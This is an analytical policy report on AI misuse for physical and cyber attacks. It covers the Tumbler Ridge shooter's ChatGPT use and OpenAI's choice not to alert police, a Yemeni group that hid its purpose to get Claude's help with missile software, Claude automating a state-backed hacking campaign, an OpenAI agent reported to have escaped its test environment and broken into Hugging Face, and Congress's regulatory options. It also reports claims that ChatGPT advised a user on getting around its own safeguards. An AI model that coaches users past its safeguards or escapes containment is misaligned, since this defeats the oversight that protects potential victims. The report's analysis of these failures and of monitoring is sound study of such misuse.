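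OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI wrote that its automated system detected her account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered banning her and reporting her to the police. The company closed the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

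Several safeguards worked roughly as designed, but Van Rootselaar opened a second account. Global News reports that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooting, despite having a system that flags repeat offenders.

After the attack, OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's use of ChatGPT. The RCMP confirmed this in a statement quoted in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a news item carried by Maryland's state intelligence center (MCAC).

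What ChatGPT wrote to her is less clear. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI asked a federal court in California to keep the chat logs sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered their release on December 8. She exempted conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons, which the plaintiffs had asked her to withhold.

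The exception suggests that ChatGPT discussed weapons with Van Rootselaar in some detail, since otherwise there would be little to withhold. It doesn't show that the discussion helped her. She attacked with a gun, but much of the withheld material may concern explosives.

The most damaging claims come from two articles in the magazine Mother Jones, which The Canadian Press summarizes. One, based on unnamed sources, says that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made and later advised her on improving it. The other says that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards. It may be possible to check the second claim against the released logs, but the conversation behind the first may stay sealed because it concerns a weapon.

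### The dispute over telling the police

A growing number of lawsuits focus on OpenAI's silence before the attack. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the families of seven victims sued in April and that people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints on September 2. The British Columbia government sued later that month, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

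The victims' lawyers say that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the RCMP. The September complaints also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but has no firsthand knowledge of it.

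Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that Lehane had no part in the decision and that the investigators report to Kwon. According to Fortune (2026), The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. The Journal's report supports the claim that there was an internal argument, but not the claim about who won it or why.

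The plaintiffs say the investigators found the threat credible, while OpenAI says it did not find planning that was both credible and imminent. Both accounts could be accurate if the investigators, eight months before the attack, saw a credible threat but no sign of when she would act. In that case, the main fault would lie in a rule that delayed police involvement until there were signs of an approaching attack.

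OpenAI has since changed its practice. In Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company says it would report the same account if it were discovered now, under its "enhanced law enforcement referral protocol". The change is probably more in how reviewers interpret the rule than in its wording, because in April the company was still promising to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk".

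OpenAI had not told Global News exactly when it relaxed its standard for calling the police. If it did so well before February, it had a second chance to report Van Rootselaar before the shooting, because it could have applied the new standard to accounts it had already banned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police. The province says only that a telephone call "could" have been enough. For a call to have been enough, the police would have had to find her, decide that the conversations justified acting, and do something whose effect lasted eight months, such as removing any guns from the house. That is plausible, but nobody can test it now.

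OpenAI has also resisted handing over records. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a court in October to review an order by British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents. In the California case, OpenAI cited the RCMP's investigation and the province's privacy law as reasons for secrecy. Judge Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal the logs, and that the province opposed sealing them.

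### How many users to report

The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*. OpenAI disputes that motive, but the volume of reports would be a real problem under a looser reporting rule.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of a company's users will attack someone this year. Under a strict rule, the company reports 500 users to the police, including three of the five. Under a looser rule, it reports 5,000, including all five. About one in every 167 reports under the strict rule identifies a future attacker. The 4,500 extra reports under the looser rule identify two more, or one in every 2,250.

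Checking 5,000 people at 20 hours each would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 officers working full time for a year. Spread over many police forces, that seems reasonable if it prevents even one school shooting. The greater harm may be to the 4,995 people who were never going to attack anyone but would be visited by police because of a story, a joke or something they wrote in anger. Some troubled people might also stop talking about violent thoughts, and the company would then lose the warning signs it was relying on.

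Volume alone is a poor excuse, though. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Companies can evidently report on that scale when the law requires it and a central body receives the reports. Threats of violence are harder to sort because a reviewer has to judge the user's intent, whereas an image of child abuse is illegal regardless of intent.

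The police can also ask the company for user data, and OpenAI counted 28 emergency requests from governments in the same six months. This helps only when the authorities already have some reason to ask. As far as the public record shows, only OpenAI had the information in June 2025.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the case shows the danger of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty would at least take the decision away from people who have to consider the company's image. It would still need a threshold for reporting, and whoever set it would have to weigh the risk of too many reports against the risk of too few, as companies do now.

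### The rocket program in Yemen

The users in the most technically ambitious case were not novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers. The group was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of other missiles. It ran several copies of Claude at once and gave them different jobs, such as writing or reviewing code.

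Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but some got through, partly because the users hid what the software was for. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

ABC News reported that users in Yemen "unsuccessfully attempted" to build missiles with Anthropic's model, Claude. That description is fair for the weapons themselves, since Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working missile. But Claude did help write guidance software, so its safeguards failed. The failed rocket test is also only limited reassurance, because engineers expect early tests to fail and learn from them.

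Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group and shared information with government and industry partners. By then the group had built its own simulation software, which runs without Claude, so the bans may not have stopped its work.

The report describes six weapons-related cases: three in China, two in Russia and the one in Yemen. In four of them, users who already had expertise and access to hardware were developing weapons or the software for them. Claude probably saved these users a lot of work, but their cases are poor evidence for GAO's worry about less-skilled attackers. They suggest that the users who gain most may be those who could have done much of the work without AI.

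Anthropic also says it recently added filters to detect and block work on powerful explosives and weapons. GAO's tests had ended months earlier, so its investigators probably never encountered these filters. Claude had other safeguards in the spring, but the timing makes it more likely that the company's strictest protections did not cover the bombing scenario.

A company is in some ways the best source on misuse of its chatbot, because it has the conversations and doesn't need to reconstruct them from a suspect's laptop. But it chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check its account. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that it catches wrongdoers. Its account is more believable because it admits that its safeguards missed requests and that the group can carry on without Claude.

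### New Delhi and Boko Haram

There is less evidence about other organized groups. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The claim comes from Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that studies how terrorists use the internet, not from the police. Even if the claim is right, ChatGPT may have refused every request. To know whether it contributed to the bombing, investigators would need its answers and some evidence that the bombers followed them.

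Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. They described strong enthusiasm for AI, but The Decoder reports that the group's use of it has remained conventional. One faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a movie so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump.

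The story is consistent with the laboratory trial, in which good explanations did not give novices practical skill. It is also somewhat credible because it makes the group look foolish. But the interviews rely on memory, and former fighters may exaggerate other successes or credit AI with ideas that came from elsewhere.

### Cases still before the courts

Prosecutors in Massachusetts have charged a teenager with murdering his mother and younger brother. They say he used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family (Tsui and Riess, 2026, *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*). The court entered a plea of not guilty in August 2026.

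Even if the prosecutors are right about the searches, the chatbot may have had little practical effect, because killing relatives at home requires no map, timetable or rare materials. The searches are probably more useful as evidence of what he was thinking, and prosecutors can use them that way whether or not ChatGPT's answers were helpful.

The man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting, Bond reports. It is unusual for a prosecutor to treat the company as a possible wrongdoer instead of a witness, but opening an investigation doesn't prove what ChatGPT said. ABC News, citing authorities, says more definitely that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings.

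Police in Montreal arrested another teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that the suspect used AI in the "potential planning". ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with this arrest. The attack never happened, so the case could eventually show how someone uses a chatbot at an earlier stage, but police have released few details.

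### What a count of cases can show

ICCT, a counterterrorism research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. These cases show that GAO's scenario of a plotter using a chatbot is realistic.

The true number is probably higher. A plot enters the count only if someone discovers it, investigators find the conversations and the authorities disclose them. If that happens in half of cases, there would be 22 plots in total rather than the 11 known, or 44 if it happens in a quarter. Plots outside Europe and North America would add more, as would killings without an extremist motive.

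A count of cases in the news also leaves out plotters who gave up after a chatbot refused to help them. The police may never learn of these people, and the only trace is an entry in a company's log. News coverage therefore includes many of the safeguards' failures and hardly any of their successes, so nobody can use it to calculate their failure rate.

Company totals don't fill this gap. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, but that figure covers all kinds of violations, including use from countries where Claude isn't available. It could include a few hundred would-be attackers or almost none. Separate counts of the accounts banned for planning violence and of those reported to the police would be much more useful.

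Cases are least useful for showing what AI caused. If 60% of people of a typical attacker's age use chatbots, then about 60% of attackers will have a chat history even if chatbots help none of them. Looking only at conversations about violence helps, but it still doesn't show whether the chatbot made a difference, because people now ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine.

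To show that the chatbot mattered, an investigator would need to find something in the attack that came from the chatbot's answers and that the attacker probably would not have found elsewhere. Public evidence does not show this for any of the cases above. The Yemen case comes closest, because Claude helped write part of the system, but the group had the skills to do at least some of that work itself.

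The lawsuits are also a limited guide to which chatbot is most dangerous. Before the September filings, NPR had found more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms, and most of the suits involved ChatGPT. But ChatGPT is very widely used, so it would probably be involved in the most lawsuits even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals.

### How real users compare with GAO's investigators

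The people in these cases differ from GAO's investigators in skill, in the time they had and in what they planned.

| | User | Time spent with the chatbot | Attack or weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's tests | Investigators posing as ordinary users | Less than 12 hours per plan | Homemade bombs and attacks on substations |
| Tumbler Ridge | 18-year-old with two accounts | Months | Shooting |
| Yemen | Group with weapons expertise | Many sessions | Guided rocket and missiles |
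| New Delhi | Cell aligned with al-Qaeda | Not public | Bombing |
| Massachusetts | Teenager awaiting trial | Not public | Killing of two relatives |

GAO's investigators are probably more skilled than the teenagers but less skilled than the rocket engineers. None of the cases in the table clearly involves the person GAO worries about most, a novice who got a workable plan for a complicated attack from a chatbot and then carried it out. That may be because such people are rare, because they fail, or because the police haven't published the details.

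The New Delhi case most closely matches GAO's bombing scenario, but the chatbot's role in it is among the least certain. None of the cases above involves the electrical grid, so for that half of GAO's study, the tests remain the better evidence of what a chatbot will provide.

Real attackers can take much longer than GAO did, so GAO may have underestimated them in one respect. In the earlier example of a plan that needs three bad answers, someone who sends 650 prompts has about a 1% chance of success if the failure rate is 1 in 1,500. At the same rate, someone who sends ten prompts a day for eight months, or about 2,400 in total, has about a 22% chance.

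A company also has more time to notice someone who plots slowly, and OpenAI did notice Van Rootselaar. GAO's tests were too short to show whether a company would eventually have reported GAO's investigators to the police. They mainly tested whether the services could withhold a plan, which is the right thing to test for a complicated bombing or an attack on a substation.

Withholding information does less to prevent a shooting by someone who already has a gun, because the attacker needs so little of it. The attacker's conversation with the chatbot may be most useful as a warning, but only if the company tells someone who can act on it.

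## The warning that AI agents will speed up attack planning

All four of GAO's tests used chatbots, so the claim that AI agents will speed up attack planning is a forecast. Agents carry out multi-step tasks by themselves and could in principle do much of the work that GAO's investigators did by hand. The closest evidence for the forecast comes from cyberattacks.

### Who has made the forecast

After the report came out, Walsh told reporters that misuse of the technology "represents a growing risk to our nation", according to ABC News. He was talking about the technology "in its current state" and didn't mention agents, though "growing" is a prediction.

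GAO had been more specific in its December 2025 paper on malicious use. It wrote that generative AI, when paired with AI that makes and adjusts its own plans, could make it possible to complete "complex and open-ended malicious instructions". That statement does not include an estimate of how soon or how often this could happen.

August Pfluger made a similar point in his March letter to GAO, writing that agents amplify extremists' activities by planning and adapting autonomously (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The activities he had just listed were mostly propaganda and recruitment, which take place largely online. It seems more plausible that agents will speed up that kind of work than a bombing.

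### What an agent would do differently

With a chatbot, the user does most of the organizing. The user asks a question, reads the answer, decides what is missing and asks another. The user also has to notice when a later answer conflicts with an earlier one.

An agent divides a goal into smaller tasks, looks things up, compares what it finds, and revises the plan when two parts don't fit together. It repeats these steps until it judges the work finished. GAO described agents similarly in a short paper (GAO-25-108519), as systems that can plan when the user hasn't spelled out the necessary actions and can then act on the user's behalf.

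GAO also wrote in that paper that agents were limited to specific purposes, such as software development and self-driving vehicles. This is out of date. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* (2026) reports that Pentagon staff were using agents for ordinary office work by May 2026. Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary for research and engineering, said people could take a "two-week task and compress it down to three hours".

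If two weeks means 80 working hours, the task went about 27 times faster. That is close to GAO's claim of hours instead of weeks, and about as uncertain. Michael was praising a program he considered a success, and he gave an example rather than a measurement. His staff were doing permitted work, so their agents were unlikely to refuse.

GAO believes chatbots have already cut attack planning from weeks to hours. If so, speeding it up further might not help an attacker much, because little planning time is left to save and the physical preparation takes as long as before. If that preparation takes six weeks, an agent that cut planning from 12 hours to one would shorten the whole project by only about 1%.

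Agents could help less-skilled people produce attack plans, which probably matters more for GAO's worry about such attackers than the hours saved. In Zhang and colleagues' biology trial, novices using AI models often did worse than the same kinds of models working alone. An agent decides what to look up next, so its user needs less skill.

An agent built on the same model as a chatbot would tend to refuse the same things. It also needs to know the goal to plan for it. Stating an attack as the goal gives the model a good reason to decline, while stating a false goal may produce a plan for the wrong thing. Lying is therefore somewhat riskier than it is with single questions, but it can still work. The weapons developers in Yemen hid the purpose of their software from Claude and got help with it.

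GAO could test the forecast with a blind-graded trial like Amazon's, with one group of novices using a chatbot and another using an agent built on the same model. Any difference between the groups would show how much novices gain when they no longer have to steer the AI themselves.

### What agents have done in computer attacks

GAO's November 20 report, *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO-27-108458), lists the use of agents to carry out several stages of an attack "with minimal human input" as one of the emerging trends. It gives two examples from 2026.

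In the June example, an attacker used AI to build a laboratory for malware (harmful software). Several agents tested the malware against different security products to find versions they would miss. GAO says the agents had instructions to find new techniques in published security research, match them to known categories of attack, try them in test environments and report the results.

This is very close to the forecast, since the agents researched, compared and revised with little help. But they worked in test environments, and GAO doesn't say in its summary whether the attacker later used the results against anyone.

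In the February example, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The attacker reportedly got into several devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. GAO describes the tools as generative AI services, not agents, so the case doesn't show what agents add. But it is an example of a low-skilled person using AI to attack on a large scale, which GAO's chatbot tests could not provide. The method was old, and basic precautions would probably have stopped most of the attack.

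GAO based both examples on industry reporting and did not investigate them itself. Security companies know these cases best, but they also sell protection against such attacks, so they have some reason to make the attackers sound impressive.

In the best-known case, Anthropic detected a spying operation in September 2025 and attributed it to hackers backed by the Chinese state. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the attackers allegedly automated 80% to 90% of the work with Claude. The hackers went after about 30 targets, according to Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an account of a December 2025 House hearing where Anthropic and Google staff testified. Claude made mistakes in its reasoning and methods and relied on existing open-source tools, but the hackers still broke into several networks.

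Human labor still limits how many operations a team can run, so raising the AI's share of the work from 80% to 90% would double that number. The same team could run ten times as many operations as before, rather than five. This assumes the percentages refer to hours of labor, which isn't clear.

Bug hunters had logged 100,222 software flaws by mid-November 2026, more than double the total for 2025, according to Lichtenberg. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, the company that keeps the count, said AI was behind most of what the company was seeing. Someone still has to install a patch for each flaw, and that work hasn't sped up nearly as much, so attackers can exploit the delay.

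This is fairly good evidence that AI makes computer attacks faster and lets attackers reach more targets. It is weaker evidence that agents invent new kinds of attack, because the hackers in the spying case used known tools and the February attacker used old passwords.

### Why physical attacks are different

Computer attacks suit an AI agent because it can check whether each step worked. If malware fails against a security product, the agent can detect the failure within seconds and try something else. An agent planning a bombing can compare documents, but it cannot determine from them whether a device would go off.

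An invented example shows how much this feedback could be worth. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Without any feedback, the chance that every step is right is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

If the agent can detect every failure and try each failed step once more, with the same chance of success, the figure becomes

(1 − 0.05^2)^20 ≈ 0.95.

In the second case, the agent can see its mistakes, but it is no more capable. An agent could look things up to correct some errors in a physical plan, such as the misplaced roads GAO found on one chatbot's map. It would have much more trouble with the technical steps.

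Hackers can also keep trying after they fail. If an attack has a 10% chance of working against any one target, and the attempts are independent, a group that tries 30 targets has about a 96% chance of at least one success. A bomber with the same 10% chance usually gets hurt or arrested after failing, or at least has to start again with new materials, so the bomber's overall chance of success stays close to 10%.

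An attack also requires work away from the computer. According to ABC News, the two grid plans included advice on acquiring equipment, but a person would still have had to get it. An agent with access to a payment card might order some items, but it can't appear in person at a licensed gun dealer, pass a background check, assemble a bomb or drive to the target. Each of these steps takes time and gives a seller, a relative or a neighbor a chance to notice something.

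The attacker also needs the nerve to carry out the attack. An agent doesn't get bored or frightened, so it could help someone finish the dull parts of planning where they might otherwise have given up. More people might then end up with a plan. They would still have to decide to kill people or risk prison, and there is little reason to think a better plan makes that decision much easier.

These limits largely disappear if the attacker can do the damage through a computer. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI may help with disruptive cyberattacks that threaten essential services. Both of GAO's grid plans called for a physical attack on substations, but a hacker causing the same economic harm through a power company's computers wouldn't need to travel or buy a weapon. The evidence on agents would apply much more directly to that kind of attack, so the forecast is more worrying for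 the grid than for the bombing scenario, although GAO did not test it.

### Whether agents are easier to monitor

An agent leaves a longer record than a chatbot. It runs searches, opens files, writes notes and perhaps places orders, and the company that operates it can log each action. An agent also has to combine the parts of a plan, so a reviewer or a filter could check the whole plan instead of hundreds of separate answers.

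The extra information could greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of ten million conversations, 100 of them with people planning violence, a filter caught 95 plotters but wrongly flagged about 100,000 other conversations. The agent's actions could provide a second check, and the company could act only when both checks raise an alarm. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the filter's, the company would catch about 90 plotters and wrongly flag about 1,000 other conversations. About one flagged conversation in 12 would involve a plotter, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 with the filter alone. In practice, the two checks would share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

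The September 2025 spying case partly supports the idea. The hackers ran most of their operation through Claude, so Anthropic could see most of it and detected them, but only after they had broken into several networks. Lee concluded from the hearing that current defenses were not built for attacks of this kind.

An attacker can also avoid leaving a complete record with any one company. The low-skilled attacker in GAO's February example used several AI services, and each company would have seen only its own part. If an attacker runs an open-source tool on their own computer, there may be no company watching. The FBI has said that someone used such a tool to automate computer intrusions, according to a November headline from ABC News. Monitoring therefore works best against people who use one popular service for everything, as many novices may but experienced hackers probably don't.

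Monitoring also has to be fast, though physical attacks leave more time than cyberattacks. An agent that breaks into a network may plan and carry out the attack in the same session, so a company that reviews its logs the next day is too late. Even if an agent finishes a bombing plan in an hour, the user still needs weeks to buy materials and build the bomb, so a review the next day could be in time. The company would still have to pass on what it found. OpenAI spotted the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack but didn't call the police.

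## Senator Hassan's planned hearings and the choices before Congress

Senator Hassan said one of her first hearings as chair of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee would cover the risks of AI and ways to improve safety, according to Mascaro. "We need to act now," she told reporters on the day GAO released its report. Her news release, which Targeted News Service carried, also announced an "AI Safety Legislative Push", so she apparently plans bills as well as hearings.

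Only the subject and rough timing of Hassan's hearings are settled. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Hassan should become chair once Democrats take control of the Senate. By early December, she did not appear to have named a date, witnesses or a bill. It is also unclear whether the hearings will cover only chatbots and physical attacks or also include AI agents and hacking.

The choice of witnesses will largely determine how much anyone learns from the hearings. Executives would probably repeat what their companies wrote to GAO. GAO's investigators and the employees who read the companies' logs could say how many prompts each plan took and when each company first noticed the account. The committee could hear sensitive testimony in a closed session, and it can subpoena records that a company doesn't want to hand over.

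### How far the report supports "when, not if"

Hassan argues that if Congress does nothing, it is "a question of when — not if" someone uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. Almost any attack that stays possible will happen eventually, so it matters more how soon. If the chance is 2% a year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years is 18%, compared with 89% if it is 20% a year. Her phrase fits both cases, though they would justify very different laws. GAO's report doesn't help determine which is more realistic, because GAO did not estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack or how many could follow the plan.

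Whether Hassan's prediction has already come true depends on what counts as using AI to plan an attack. If asking a chatbot for advice is enough, it probably has, since authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada did so. If she means an attack that would have failed or never happened without AI, no public case clearly shows one.

The report better supports her claim that the threat is "no longer theoretical", at least with respect to the attack plans. But GAO tested no policies and made no recommendations, so the report provides no evidence that a new law would prevent the attack she expects. Even if a law made the four services much safer, an attacker could still use something else. The House Homeland Security Committee says researchers briefed House members in April on extremists' growing use of "uncensored" models, which lack the usual safeguards. This trend is a reason to take Hassan's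 warning seriously, but it also weakens the case for rules that apply only to the largest companies.

### Who might vote for a law

Neither the White House nor any leading Republican appears to have responded publicly to GAO's report, so their likely positions must be inferred from their broader statements and actions on AI. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects Democrats to face "stiff opposition" from the Trump administration, which has a hands-off policy on AI.

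The administration did intervene in June, when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration what legal authority it intended to use for such restrictions and which officials were responsible for judging a model's risks. So part of the disagreement is over whether Congress should write general rules or the president should decide case by case.

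Some Republicans in Congress want to act. In November 2025 the House passed a bill by August Pfluger that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist organizations use generative AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats* (2026). MeriTalk's *Rep Pfluger Warns of AI Threat Seeks GAO Probe* reported that the Senate had not voted on the bill, which was still in the committee Hassan is due to lead. It will expire in early January unless the Senate passes it, but she could easily take up a new version. Such a bill would be a modest step, and its focus on terrorist organizations might leave out lone users like the one GAO's investigators pretended to be.

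MeriTalk also notes that Hassan and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, had jointly called for a coordinated response to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing in September for a vote on their own AI bill.

The day after GAO released its report, 26 House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of them are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). To explain the launch, the founders cited events other than GAO's report, chiefly a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The founders want "targeted" measures that would not hold back innovation.

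Hassan will need some of these Republicans. Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a November 19 letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so even then at least four Republicans would have to join. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which in the Senate means 67 votes if every senator votes, including at least 11 Republicans. A narrow bill therefore has a better chance. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate in September, but warned that regulation might not come quickly.

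Democrats also disagree about what kind of committee should handle AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee in the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to become majority leader, wants a joint committee with the House, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). The debate was unresolved on November 20, when the Associated Press published *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). It affects Hassan because her committee mainly oversees homeland security and the workings of government. Rules for commercial products usually go through the Commerce Committee, and changes to liability often go through Judiciary. She can hold a hearing on all of these subjects, but other chairs may write the law.

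### What the current rules cover

At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord is about AI in general, because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six include all four companies whose chatbots GAO tested, since Grok now belongs to SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies must hire auditors a month before that deadline, so an early hearing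 may come too soon to examine any results.

California and New York have laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

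Neither law seems to cover what GAO found. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts with the scale of the harm, which must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A large bomb could do that. But the model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
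- by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

A conventional bomb isn't on the list of weapons. GAO's scenarios also had a human attacker in charge, and the chatbots did what the user asked. So a vehicle bomb planned with a chatbot would probably fall outside the definition even if it killed hundreds of people.

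The same is true of an attack on a substation with a gun or a drone. The damage threshold could also be an obstacle, because much of the cost of a blackout is lost business rather than damaged property. An AI agent that acted on its own to shut down a power company's computers could qualify, so the law may cover a digital attack on the grid but not a physical one with the same effect.

California also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. GAO conceded that the information in its plans was not new, so a company could argue that this exclusion applies. However, a complete plan may not be "substantially similar" to facts scattered across many websites.

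Congress could close the gap by adding explosives and physical attacks on infrastructure to a federal definition. It would then have to decide how much help from a chatbot meets that definition, since giving the location of a substation technically helps someone attack it.

### Required outside testing

Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and Hickenlooper wants policies that support a range of outside evaluators. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, thinks federal agencies and the National Laboratories should lead the testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Few private firms can match the federal laboratories' expertise on weapons, but independent firms could test more services and would face less political pressure.

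GAO's main finding is most relevant to a testing law, since the gaps it found remained despite the companies' own tests. An audit of a company's procedures could easily have missed those gaps, because the written procedures may look sound. A testing law would therefore be more useful if it required some covert tests of the finished service.

A pass mark would be hard to set. If a service had to withstand ten covert attempts in a row, one that fails 5% of attempts would pass about 60% of the time, and one that fails 20% would pass about 11% of the time. The rule would reject the worse service most of the time, but it would also reject the better one about 40% of the time. Even this test would require more attempts on each service than GAO made on all four combined.

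Hassan could ask GAO to repeat its tests every year, which wouldn't require a law. Congress could then use the results to check the companies' claims of improvement while it debates a bill.

### Incident reports and a duty to warn

A law requiring companies to report incidents only works if they notice them. The most useful question for each of the four companies is when it first learned that its chatbot had written an attack plan. If it learned from GAO, a reporting law would have changed nothing, and Congress should probably work on detection first.

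The law would also need to define what triggers a report. California's reporting rule mostly covers incidents in which someone has been hurt or a model has escaped control, so it would not have applied to GAO's tests. A duty to report every harmful answer would give regulators too many minor cases to review. A better trigger might be a conversation that produces most of a workable plan, which is closer to what GAO looked for.

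A duty to warn the police raises the question of how imminent an attack must look before a company reports it, a problem the Tumbler Ridge case exposed. Two of GAO's four plans gave an exact date and time, which is about as clear a sign of imminence as a company is likely to get.

Hassan could ask the two companies whose chatbots wrote those plans whether an employee ever read them. A legal duty might have made a difference if someone read them and took no action, but it would have had no effect if nobody read them. She could also ask whether any of the four companies considered reporting the investigators. GAO mentioned no call to the police in its summary.

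### Liability

Van Hollen also wants to hold developers liable for the risks their products create. Both sides in a lawsuit could use GAO's findings. Victims could argue that large developers can't claim they didn't foresee this kind of misuse after November 18, 2026, especially given Anthropic's concession to GAO. The companies could reply that the information was already public and that the attacker lied to get it.

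Victims would have the most trouble showing that the chatbot made a difference, and GAO's tests can't show that in an individual case. Congress could make this easier, for example by requiring companies to keep dangerous conversations long enough for a court to examine them. Or it could make a company liable only if it fell short of a set standard of care, which would reward good safeguards without requiring perfect ones. Liability would give companies a financial reason to improve their safeguards before anyone gets hurt, though it probably wouldn't deter attackers.

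### No new law

Some critics on the left also doubt that Congress needs new laws. Two months before GAO's report, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Democrats could use existing laws instead of panicking. They suspected that the talk of slowing AI down might have more to do with Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances than with safety.

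Bombing a hotel or shooting at a substation is already a crime, but existing law covers the chatbot company less well. A federal explosives statute (18 U.S.C. 842(p)) makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb while intending that the instruction be used for a violent federal crime, or knowing that the person plans to commit one. A company whose chatbot gave instructions in response to a false story would normally have neither the intent nor the knowledge. Civil lawsuits are possible, but courts are still working out how liability law applies to chatbots.

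The best evidence for waiting would be a repeat of GAO's tests in which the current models produced no attack plans. The uplift trials also give some support to waiting, because chatbots often helped novices less than their answers suggested. But the companies had ample opportunity to fix these weaknesses voluntarily before the spring, and GAO still obtained four plans.

Democrats seem unlikely to choose this option. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (December 4, 2026) describes a party that thinks AI's rapid growth demands action. But if they can't find enough Republican votes, the result will be the same, with only the voluntary accord and the state laws in place.

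## What the findings mean for first responders and power companies

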